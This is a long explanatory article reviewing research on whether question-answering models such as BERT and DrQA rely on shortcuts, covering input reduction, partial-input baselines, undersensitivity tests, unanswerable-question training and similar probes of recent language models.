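The control scored 26.42 in total. Dividing 10.2 by BERT's normal F1 of 88.0 suggests that about 12% of questions can reduce to nothing.

Even if the true share of questions reduced to no words is 12%, the third explanation cannot account for those questions, and the passage presumably helps with many of the others. Among reduced questions that do contain words, the most common tokens are "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". A person can read "who" as a request for a name, which is the answer-type cue from the second explanation. Longpre and colleagues point out that these words are also common in full questions, which makes it hard to tell how much they contribute.

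### Datasets can share shortcuts

The transfer test is evidence against shortcuts only if each dataset has different ones. Longpre and colleagues expected this because the datasets were made in different ways, but some cues are likely to work in almost any dataset. Sen and Saffari wrote a program that uses only the first word of a question. For "who" it returns the first person named in the passage, for "when" the first date, and for "where" the first place. On four of their five datasets, this program reached more than 40% of the F1 of a trained BERT model.

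Longpre and colleagues' opening example also looks like a familiar shortcut. The question asks for the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema, and its reduced form is "news". The answer is "Classic", from the passage's phrase "the restored Classic the United Kingdom's last surviving news cinema". The leftover word appears a few words after the answer, so a model that looks for a name near a matching word could find it. That rule would work on any dataset whose questions share words with their passages. A person who saw only "news" might well make the same guess.

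Researchers often test a SQuAD model on other datasets to see whether it has learned more than SQuAD's shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice using ten SQuAD-trained models, five of them among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The study ranked the models by their scores on each dataset and, separately, by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. Like the debiasing study by Mikula and colleagues, it measured reliance on a shortcut by how much a model's accuracy dropped on SQuAD questions where the shortcut didn't work.

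They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Ten models form 45 pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by 45. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. TriviaQA's ranking agreed well with the shortcut ranking, with a τ above 0.8. The τ was 0.75 for NewsQA and 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set. But it was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, so a high score on either of these is almost no evidence that a model avoids the known shortcuts.

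The researchers then trained a large RoBERTa model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts, again on SQuAD questions.

| Training set | Average relative drop in accuracy where a shortcut fails |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| Natural Questions | 3.22% |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
| SearchQA | 16.21% |

These five datasets are among the six that Longpre and colleagues trained on. Models never trained on SQuAD relied on its shortcuts about as much as a SQuAD-trained model did, or far more. The large drops for TriviaQA and SearchQA may be partly due to unfamiliar questions, which could be especially hard when no shortcut applies. Even so, the results seriously weaken the transfer argument, because models that learn the same shortcuts from different datasets should be able to answer some of each other's reduced questions.

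Štefánik and colleagues did not test reduced questions, so their study doesn't show that shared shortcuts caused the 46.6%. The transfer test results are at least consistent with that explanation. For BERT, reduced HotpotQA questions closed an average of 66% of the gap, while reduced SearchQA questions closed only 28%. Shared shortcuts could account for this difference, because SearchQA's *Jeopardy!* clues are statements, which usually lack a question word to indicate the type of answer. But a useful signal could also be weaker in text of such a different kind.

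### An experiment that could separate them

A shared shortcut and a useful signal lead to different results only where the known cues point to the wrong answer. The transfer test could be adapted to look at those cases:

1. A model trained on one dataset, such as NewsQA, reduces a set of SQuAD questions.
2. The researchers divide the reduced questions by whether answer type, word overlap or position would lead to the right answer in the passage.
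3. For each reduced question, they make a control fragment from the same original, with the same number of question words and the same number of words that occur in the passage.
4. A model trained on a third dataset answers both versions.

The third step matters because Longpre and colleagues matched their random fragments only for length. A fragment that keeps "who" can beat one that keeps "of the" just because "who" indicates the type of answer. If the reduced questions beat the new controls only where the cues work, the transfer comes from shared shortcuts. If their advantage were equally large where the cues fail, that would be evidence of a useful signal, although an unidentified shortcut could also explain it.

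The closest equivalent of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues would be to train a new model on reduced questions alone and test it on full ones. This would show whether the fragments can teach a model anything about answering real questions. But input reduction uses the original model's answer to decide which words to keep, so the choice of words could reveal the answer, as the choice of pixels may have done for Carter and colleagues. Reducing the questions with a model trained on another dataset would limit this problem without removing it.

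Researchers could test this explanation without a complete list of cues by changing the passage. In the Tesla example, they could rewrite the text so that Tesla spends Astor's money on the lighting system and someone else pays for the Colorado Springs experiments, while keeping both phrases where they are. The right answer to the full question would then be the lighting system. If DrQA still answered the reduced question "did" with the experiments, it would be relying on something other than how the money was spent. If it switched to the lighting system, and made similar switches on many other rewritten passages, that would be the kind of evidence the third explanation now lacks.

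## Does answering a reduced question show that the model ignored the full one?

The three explanations concern how a model answers a question that has lost most of its words. As Longpre and colleagues point out, later researchers often took such answers as a sign that the model had not learned the task properly. The argument has four steps:

1. The reduced question is meaningless.
2. The model gives it the same answer as the full question.
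3. The model therefore didn't need the deleted words.
4. So it doesn't use those words when they are present.

Step 1 is true for most human readers, although a model may still get information from the leftover words. Input reduction guarantees step 2. Step 3 holds only for the words that the search deleted, which it selected because deleting them did little harm. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed the key name or phrase from 142 factual questions without any such search, and the share that five language models answered correctly fell from 59.9% to 31.8%.

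A correct answer to a reduced question does not show that the model ignored the full one. A cue in the reduced question can be enough to produce the right answer, even if the model uses more of the question when it has more.

### Two models that input reduction can't tell apart

Two hypothetical models read the passage about the Super Bowl teams. One has never learned to use team names. The other uses them, but defaults to Stanford University when the question names no team.

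| Question | Model that ignores the name | Model that uses the name |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice? | Stanford University | Stanford University |
| Where did the practice? | Stanford University | Stanford University |
| Where did the Panthers practice? | Stanford University | San Jose State |

Input reduction compares only the first two rows, where the models agree.

Importance scores can miss the difference too. Suppose the second model chooses between two spans, and its confidence in Stanford University depends on that span's lead in points:

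$$P(\text{Stanford}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{lead}}}$$

Suppose the lead is 5 points when the question names no team, "Broncos" adds 4 points, and "Panthers" subtracts 9. The model's confidence in Stanford University is then 0.993 with no name, 0.9999 with "Broncos" and 0.018 with "Panthers". Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" reverses the answer, even though "Broncos" looks unimportant when deleting it lowers the confidence by less than 0.01.

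The real DrQA was less certain than this. Its start probability was low enough that the name "Broncos" could have raised it noticeably. The name didn't, which is some evidence that DrQA made little use of it.

Step 4 also leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose the model could answer the Tesla question correctly from "did" alone or from "money" alone. By step 4, the first result would show that the model ignores every other word, including "money", and the second would show that it ignores "did". Together, they would show that it ignores the whole question, even if removing the question changed its answer.

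Programming tasks show that models can rely on words they could do without. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered 50 problems from the practice site LeetCode and ran the models' programs on the original tests. With 90% of the prompt deleted, three models still passed in about 85% of cases. When the researchers instead reversed decisive words, for example by changing "max" to "min", 54% of the same three models' programs no longer passed, which means many of their solutions depended on those words.

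Both figures are rough. The paper also describes the procedure as deleting a tenth of the remaining words at each of ten steps, which would leave about 35% of the original words. And a program can fail the original tests because it is faulty, not because the model noticed the new wording. But the experiment suggests that the deleted words were unnecessary because the function's name stayed in place, which may be enough to identify a well-known problem. When a neutral name was used instead, the median pass rate after the deletions was 65%.

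### Success and failure on part of the input

Partial-input tests, in which researchers train a separate model on only part of the input, can lead to the same mistake. If that model does well, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on the full input may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from flawed examples. A person shown only half of each example has to rely on the flaws, but might still learn to do the task properly if shown the whole example.

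They tested this on SNLI, a textual entailment dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. A RoBERTa model trained on only one sentence of each pair chose the right label 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on both. They then looked for examples where the second sentence probably gave the label away, and rewrote the first sentence so that a different label became correct.

In one original example, the first sentence describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the second sentence, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the rewritten version, the first sentence describes the girl sitting on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the second sentence now follows. A model that used only the second sentence would still label the pair a contradiction.

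They made 50 such edits for each change of label. The table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa model trained on both sentences.

| Original label | Now follows | Now neither | Now contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neither | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradicts | 90% | 78% | – |

Another 300 edited examples came from a related task, in which a model decides whether a new sentence makes a claim more or less likely. Accuracy on these examples was 75% in one direction and 76% in the other. A simple model based on short word sequences got only 16% of the edited SNLI examples right, so the edits had not just added new giveaway words.

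The RoBERTa model clearly used the first sentence, but the paper's title goes too far in saying that such models don't ignore context. The average accuracy in the table is 73%, well below the usual 91%, and the model was wrong more often than right when the correct label changed from "neither" to "follows". In some of its mistakes, it confidently repeated the old label. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more cautiously that success on partial input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, which further tests have to confirm.

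Failure on partial input can mislead as well. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by hiding the label in both halves of an entailment example. They added one code word to the first sentence and another to the second, so that together the code words determined the label:

| Code word in first sentence | B in second | D in second | F in second |
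|---|---|---|---|
| A | follows | neither | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | follows | neither |
| E | neither | contradicts | follows |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so someone who knows only one of the code words has a one-in-three chance of guessing the label. A model trained on either sentence alone can't use the code, but a model trained on both can get every label right without understanding any of the text.

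They also found a less artificial case in SNLI. A BERT model trained on only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the examples it could not solve from the second sentence alone. With the extra word, for instance, it correctly decided that "The young boy is crying" contradicts a sentence ending in "camera". The training data contain many children who smile at cameras, so this was a reasonable guess, but the first sentence could just as well have described a child crying at one.

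The most important known shortcut in SQuAD, word overlap, depends on both the question and the passage. Kaushik and Lipton's models did badly on SQuAD when either was missing, but that result can't rule out a shortcut that needs both.

### Replacing part of the input

Researchers can test the full-input model itself on altered examples instead of training a separate model. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues replaced one part of the input with the corresponding part of another example rather than deleting it, because a model may respond oddly to incomplete input. For example, a SQuAD 2.0 question might be paired with another example's passage about immune reactions, and a model that uses the passage should abstain.

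They define attentiveness as how often the model changes its prediction after such a replacement. They measured it only on examples where the model's original prediction was not a default such as "no answer" or "neither", and tried five random replacements for each. The table shows the range across models from six families, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5.

| Dataset | Task | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
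| SQuAD 2.0 | Question answering | 97.6–99.5% |
| RTE | Entailment | 97.0–100% |
| PAWS | Recognising paraphrases | 78.7–100% |
| MNLI | Entailment | 46.9–81.8% |

On MNLI, models often kept their label when the first sentence came from an unrelated example. In five of the six model families, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but less attentive to the first sentence. Similarly, when the researchers gave GPT-3 nine worked examples in its prompt instead of none, its accuracy on MNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

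These results don't directly contradict those of Srikanth and Rudinger, who used SNLI. Elazar and colleagues excluded that dataset because its sentences come from captions of similar photographs, so two random sentences were often related. What models ignore seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

The test behind the SQuAD 2.0 figures is easy, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that models read both the question and the passage. A random passage shares few words with the question, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap could get a nearly perfect score. It is much easier to notice that a question about Tesla doesn't belong with a passage on immune reactions than to notice that a question about the Broncos has become one about the Panthers.

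### Changing the meaning of the question

A harder test is to change the question slightly, in a way that should change the answer. In one SQuAD passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When the question was "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", a large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 answered "San Mateo" with 0.98 confidence. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer". The model still answered "San Mateo", with 0.99 confidence.

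This is an example of undersensitivity, which means keeping the same answer when a change in the question's meaning should have changed the answer. It is better evidence than the reduced question "did" because the new question is grammatical rather than a strange fragment. The model had also trained on unanswerable questions, so it could have abstained.

Welbl and colleagues found such questions automatically. They collected names and other words from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD's training set, with an average of 5,126 names of each type and 2,337 words for each part of speech. One version of the search replaces names with others of the same type, such as "Italy" with "Las Vegas". (The program had presumably taken Fort Caroline for a person.) The other replaces words with the same part of speech, such as "patronized" with "betrayed". The attack succeeds if the new question *x*′ makes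 the model more confident in its original answer *ŷ* than the old question *x* did:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

If no replacement succeeds, the search keeps the five most promising questions and changes another word in each. Two settings, the number of rounds (*ρ*) and the maximum number of random replacements considered at each step (*η*), limit the search to 5 × *ρ* × *η* runs of the model, or 7,680 with six rounds and 256 replacements.

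With only one round and 32 replacements, changing ordinary words succeeded on more than 60% of the questions BERT had answered. Larger searches raised this to 95%. Changing names succeeded less often, reaching 54.7% with the larger searches.

Some of the new questions were not fair tests, so the researchers checked 100 successful attacks of each kind by hand.

| | Ordinary words replaced | Names replaced |
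|---|---|---|
| Valid: the answer should change | 51% | 84% |
| Ungrammatical | 10% | 6% |
| Incoherent | 24% | 5% |
| Same answer still correct | 15% | 5% |

Multiplying the highest success rates by the shares of valid attacks suggests that the search found a valid attack on about 48% of questions for ordinary words and 46% for names. This rough estimate is probably low, since a question with one invalid attack may also have valid ones.

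But this doesn't mean that BERT ignored nearly half of all names. As with input reduction, the search needs only one success. If each of 32 replacements had just a 3% chance of working, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.97^{32} \approx 0.62$$

That would be enough to explain a success rate above 60%, even if BERT responded sensibly to almost every replacement. But the criterion is also strict, because it excludes cases where BERT kept its answer with slightly lower confidence. The most useful figure would be how often a single random replacement left the answer unchanged, but the study doesn't report it.

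BERT was less confident in its original answers to the vulnerable questions, averaging 72.9% compared with 83.8% on the others, and it was less often right. Questions beginning with "what" made up 42.1% of the vulnerable group and 56.4% of the rest. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "what" gives little indication of the type of answer, so the model has to use more of the question. If they are right, models neglect names mainly when the cue to the answer's type is enough to find the answer.

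The weakness also varied between models. The search for new names succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was vulnerable.

### Which words the models use

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, combined altered questions with a more thorough importance score. The gradient score used in input reduction measures how the confidence responds to small changes in the full question. Their method, integrated gradients, starts with an empty question *x*′ and gradually turns it into the full question *x*, adding up each word's effect along the way:

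$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model's confidence in its answer, *α* is how far the change has progressed, and *a*ᵢ is the score for one component of the input. The scores add up to the difference in confidence between the full question and the empty one. This makes the method less likely to miss a word whose effect has leveled off by the time the question is complete, such as "Broncos" in the invented example.

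They first studied a network that answers questions about pictures. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". Most of the score went to words such as "how" and "bricks". The network also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

The researchers then replaced the subjects of many questions with unrelated nouns such as "tweet" and "childhood". The network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. Unlike the search by Welbl and colleagues, this test used the same list of nouns for every question, so the result doesn't come from trying replacements until one works. But the researchers had chosen nouns that the network usually gave little weight. The network also kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question, so many of its answers would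 probably have stayed the same whatever the new subject was.

The network did not ignore the question altogether. Adding the phrase "in not many words" to the start of questions shouldn't affect the answers, but it cut the network's accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. The network gave too little weight to some important words and too much to some irrelevant ones.

Mudrakarta and colleagues found the same uneven pattern on SQuAD, using QANet and Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. One question asks whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV. The word "Super" had a low score, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer. Another question asks where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. "Australia" had a high score, and a distracting sentence about New Zealand did not change the answer until the researchers put "Australia" into it.

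In 1,000 cases, the distracting sentence failed to mislead QANet 63% of the time if it lacked a noun or adjective with a high score, and 40% of the time otherwise. QANet therefore used parts of the full question, and those words helped protect it from irrelevant sentences. But it could ignore a word that determined the answer, even in a question it normally got right.

### Training with unanswerable questions

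Models may ignore details in a question because ordinary SQuAD questions can usually be answered without them. If a passage mentions only one renaming, a model can answer the Fort Caroline question without checking what the Spanish renamed. SQuAD 2.0 should make such checks worthwhile, since many of its unanswerable questions differ from answerable ones only in a detail.

Training on unanswerable questions appears to help. With one round and 32 replacements, Welbl and colleagues successfully changed a name in 70% of questions for a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 and 34% for one trained on SQuAD 2.0. However, the SQuAD 1.1 model can't abstain. If the question is about Robert Oppenheimer, it still has to choose a span, and "San Mateo" may be the best one available. Welbl and colleagues caution that this makes its results difficult to interpret.

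In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained three models on each version of SQuAD and tested them on passages with distracting sentences. All the test questions were answerable. The table gives F1 scores on the passages with distracting sentences.

| | Trained on 1.1 | Trained on 2.0 | Trained on 2.0, not allowed to abstain |
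|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions lowered the models' scores, but many of the new errors were abstentions. The distracting sentence made RoBERTa switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions after training on SQuAD 1.1, but on only 8.0% after training on SQuAD 2.0. On another 20.5%, the model trained on 2.0 switched to abstaining. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, all three models trained on 2.0 did better than their counterparts trained on 1.1. The models trained on 2.0 had learned to reject many of the false answers, but they then abstained on questions that the rest of the passage still answered.

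Tran and colleagues suspected that the models picked the sentence most similar to the question and abstained if that sentence didn't fit. To test this, they added sentences that repeated the question with "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice someone leaves "independent", they added that a certain choice is left "not independent". The original answer remained in the passage, but the models' F1 fell by 57 to 61 points. On about 40% of the questions, the models switched from the right answer to abstaining.

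The models had evidently become more sensitive to mismatched details. But they could still check for mismatches in only one sentence, chosen by word overlap, so the training may have replaced one shortcut with a more demanding one.

### Why altered questions helped more than reduced ones

Welbl and colleagues also trained models on their own altered questions, with "no answer" as the correct response. The training loss added these questions, Ω′, to the normal ones, Ω:

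$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\Omega) + \lambda L(\Omega')$$

One version used replacement names chosen at random. The other used names found by searching for replacements that fooled the model at that point in training. Random replacements worked better, reducing the success rate of the largest name search from 54.7% to 18.9%, while the other version reduced it to 28.3%. The improvement also held for names that the model had not seen during this training.

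Overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5, but F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. The model may therefore have learned, in part, to abstain more often.

In another experiment, Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question, and tested it on passages that contained several. All the test questions had answers, so more frequent abstention can't explain the result.

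| Answer type | Ordinary training | With altered questions | Ordinary training on varied passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

For numbers, the altered questions raised F1 by 10.9 points, about a third of the difference between BERT's score and what it could reach after training on varied passages. For people's names, the gain was slightly less than a quarter of the corresponding difference.

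In tests by Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, retraining on reduced questions did not make models more robust on average. One reason is probably that a model can recognise a reduced question by its length or broken grammar, so it can learn to be unsure about fragments without changing how it reads complete questions. "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" is full-length and grammatical. To tell it apart from the original, a model has to compare the name with the passage, as it must when a passage contains several possible answers.

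The two methods also train the model to respond differently. The penalty on reduced questions trains it to spread its probability over the passage, although some fragments may contain a useful clue. The altered questions train it to abstain, which is usually the correct response to them.

Differences between the tests may also explain some of the contrast. The results were closer for SQuAD-trained models facing distracting sentences, where altered questions raised F1 by 4.3 points on the harder of two test sets, compared with the 3.1 points from reduced questions. Neither group compared both methods on the same model.

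### A test for a particular model

The best test of whether a model uses a word is to replace it with one that makes a different span in the passage correct. For example, replacing "Broncos" in the Broncos question gives "Where did the Panthers practice for the Super Bowl?" The new question is as natural as the original, and the model doesn't need to abstain to get it right. Choosing one replacement per question in advance would avoid trying replacements until one works.

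The test also needs edits that should not change the answer, such as replacing "practice" with "train". Otherwise, a model that changes its answer after every edit would appear to use the full question. For the same reason, Ismailov and Asanova recommend measuring how models respond to both kinds of edit.

Combining this with input reduction would show how often step 4 is wrong. Researchers could collect questions from which the loop had deleted a decisive word, then replace that word in the full question so that the right answer changes. If the model usually kept its old answer, this would show that it ignores the deleted words. If it usually switched to the new right answer, this would show that it uses those words when they are present, even though it can answer without them.

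Passing the test wouldn't prove that the model understands the question. A model could find San Jose State by looking for a place near the word "Panthers", which is the type-and-overlap shortcut. That shortcut is harder to use when the relation between the words changes. Asking "Who beat the Broncos?" and "Who did the Broncos beat?" about a passage that reports one win and one loss for the team would show whether the model can tell the questions apart, which Weissenborn and colleagues' simple model could not do.

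## Do current language models still answer questions stripped of their meaning?

DrQA had to answer with a stretch of the passage, so when a question was reduced to "did", it could not ask what the user meant. Today's language models write free text, so they can object to a question, ask for the missing words, or guess what the user wanted and say that they are guessing.

Current language models may also answer a reduced question correctly from what they learned in training, a possibility that hardly arose with DrQA. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is part of most language models' training data, and its questions and answers have been online since 2016. A model may be able to answer what Tesla spent Astor's money on without the passage, and the two names may be enough to produce the answer.

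No one appears to have published results of input reduction on a language model from 2025 or 2026, but several related tests each provide part of the answer.

### Deleting words from prompts

The closest test is *CAVEWOMAN*, which measures whether people can save money by giving language models telegraphic prompts. It covers eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five benchmarks of arithmetic, science, common sense and yes-or-no questions. A program deletes words by part of speech at four levels of severity. Its rules would shorten the Tesla question like this:

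| Level | What the program keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? |
| 1 | All but articles, prepositions and similar words | What did Tesla spend Astor's money? |
| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | did Tesla spend Astor money |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | Tesla Astor money |

Level 4 keeps the first 15 tokens of level 3, which makes no difference to such a short question.

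Accuracy fell as the program deleted more words, in the worst cases to below 10%. Random guessing would score at least 20% on every benchmark except the arithmetic one, so a score that low on any of the others would mean that many responses contained no usable answer. The scoring program looks for an answer in each response and compares it with the correct one, so a model that asked for the missing words would score the same as one that answered wrongly. The responses also got longer. At level 1, GPT-5.4 averaged 18 extra tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 13, which could be extra reasoning or remarks about the strange wording.

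*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that even removing punctuation, articles and other common words consistently lowered the accuracy of several language models on academic questions and on questions about long texts. It also found that seemingly trivial tokens still mattered when GPT-4o removed only the words and punctuation it classed as safe to delete.

But these results don't show that current models behave differently from those of 2018, because fixed rules delete words whether or not the model relies on them. BERT also did badly on random fragments of questions, even though input reduction could shorten the same questions without changing its answers.

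*FrugalPrompt* (2025) is closer to input reduction because it removes the tokens with the lowest importance scores. Across four tasks, most models maintained their performance when prompts were cut by 20%. That cut would remove two or three words from an average SQuAD question, whereas input reduction removed more than nine.

The stopping rule of input reduction also has a recent equivalent. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) deletes text from a prompt for as long as the content of the model's output stays the same. It removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. Larger models tolerated more deletion, with an average of 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 44.1% for the smaller Mistral-Small-24B. However, these were few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples before the question, and the method shortened the examples, not the question.

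### "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) replaced words instead of deleting them. A language model answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gave the same answer after they replaced every word except "Paris" with an unrelated word of the same part of speech, which made the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

They suspect a shortcut based on grammar. If the training data often use the same sequence of parts of speech for questions about geography, a model might learn to treat that sequence as a sign that it should name a country. It could then give the right answer even if the words made no sense. The researchers call such a sequence a syntactic template, and they test for reliance on it with five wordings:

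| Wording | Example | Same grammar? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

In a controlled experiment, researchers took pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They gave each type of fact its own deliberately vague template. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 of these examples, then tested the models with the usual template for each fact and with templates borrowed from other types of fact.

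The table shows accuracy for the versions of OLMo-2 that can follow instructions. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training.

| Test wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, usual template | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Antonym, usual template | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Exact, borrowed template | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
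| Random words, usual template | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Random words, borrowed template | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Antonyms made almost no difference, although they changed the meaning of the questions. This is the strongest result in the experiment, and it matches the undersensitivity that Welbl and colleagues found in BERT. Paraphrases that preserved the meaning hurt performance more than antonyms did, especially in the smallest model.

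The example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" belongs with the random words, where the models usually failed. The largest model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time. If grammar had produced the correct answers, accuracy on random words should have been higher with the usual template than with a borrowed one, but it was slightly lower. So the table gives little reason to think that grammar explains why a model answers the Paris example with "France".

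The experiment also made models unusually likely to learn the grammatical shortcut, because the wording was so vague that little apart from the name and the template indicated which fact to give. The experiment shows that language models can learn to rely on templates, but ordinary training data offer many other clues.

Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a public collection of instructions with matching responses, to test whether existing models had learned the shortcut. One FlanV2 task is to judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 with templates they classed as familiar and 0.36 with the others. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 1.00 and 0.44, respectively.

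These drops are hard to interpret because of how the researchers sorted the templates. They counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had answered correctly with the exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that has failed with one wording will probably fail again when a synonym replaces a word or two, whatever the reason for the first failure. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative, since they couldn't confirm that OpenAI had trained the model on FlanV2. They tested no models that reason before answering.

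### Knowing the answer already

A person who had to answer "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" might well say "France", because the word "Paris" alone makes that a sensible guess. A single answer like this from a model is therefore weak evidence of how it reads questions.

Shaib and colleagues check for memorised facts by comparing scores across wordings and templates. A model that simply associates Paris with France should do well with all five wordings and any template. OLMo-2 did badly with random words and with borrowed templates, so memorised pairs can't fully explain its scores.

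Llama-4-Maverick, by contrast, was almost as accurate with unfamiliar templates as with familiar ones on a textual entailment task. Its accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81 with synonyms and from 0.60 to 0.56 with random words. Shaib and colleagues take this stability as a sign of memorisation. But the two sentences to compare stay in the prompt when the instructions become nonsense, and a capable model might infer the task from them. Their check can't distinguish this from remembering the answer.

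For SQuAD questions, a more direct check is to ask the full question without the passage. If a model still answers "Colorado Springs experiments", its answer to a reduced version of the question is no evidence of how it uses the passage. Researchers can also change the passage to contradict what the model learned in training, for example by having Tesla spend the money on a laboratory in Boston.

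### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Deleting the whole question is a more extreme version of input reduction. In a multiple-choice test, the model then has to choose among the answer options without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) introduced this test for language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. They tested four open models, the largest being LLaMA-2 70B, on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text).

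In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did significantly better than a program that always chooses the most common letter. LLaMA-2 chose the right HellaSwag ending 58.5% of the time, 33 percentage points above that baseline. HellaSwag may be especially easy to exploit because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so writing style could reveal the answer.

The researchers considered three explanations, the first being that the models had memorised the benchmark. To test this, they restored the question but removed everything that distinguished the options, either by writing the correct answer next to all four letters, by leaving the letters blank, or by leaving the options out entirely. Only a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer could do well. The models' scores rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence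 that the models hadn't memorised the letters, but a model could still have seen the text of an answer in training and recognised it among the options.

A second possibility was that some options look correct on their own. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true, then converted the replies into a score on the four-way test. A model that accepted the right option and one wrong option scored 1/2, because it would have to guess between them. If it rejected the right option but accepted another, it scored 0, and if it rejected all four, it scored 1/4. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all four options together, so they must have compared the options, for example by noticing one even number among three odd ones. The results for HellaSwag were mixed.

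The third explanation was that models can work out the missing question. When the researchers asked the models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, accuracy was about the same as when they asked only for an answer. They examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 had chosen the right option and written a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original.

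### Is guessing the question a flaw?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the benchmarks ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects. They argue that success without the question is not always a flaw.

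All the models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer without the question improved its accuracy only slightly.

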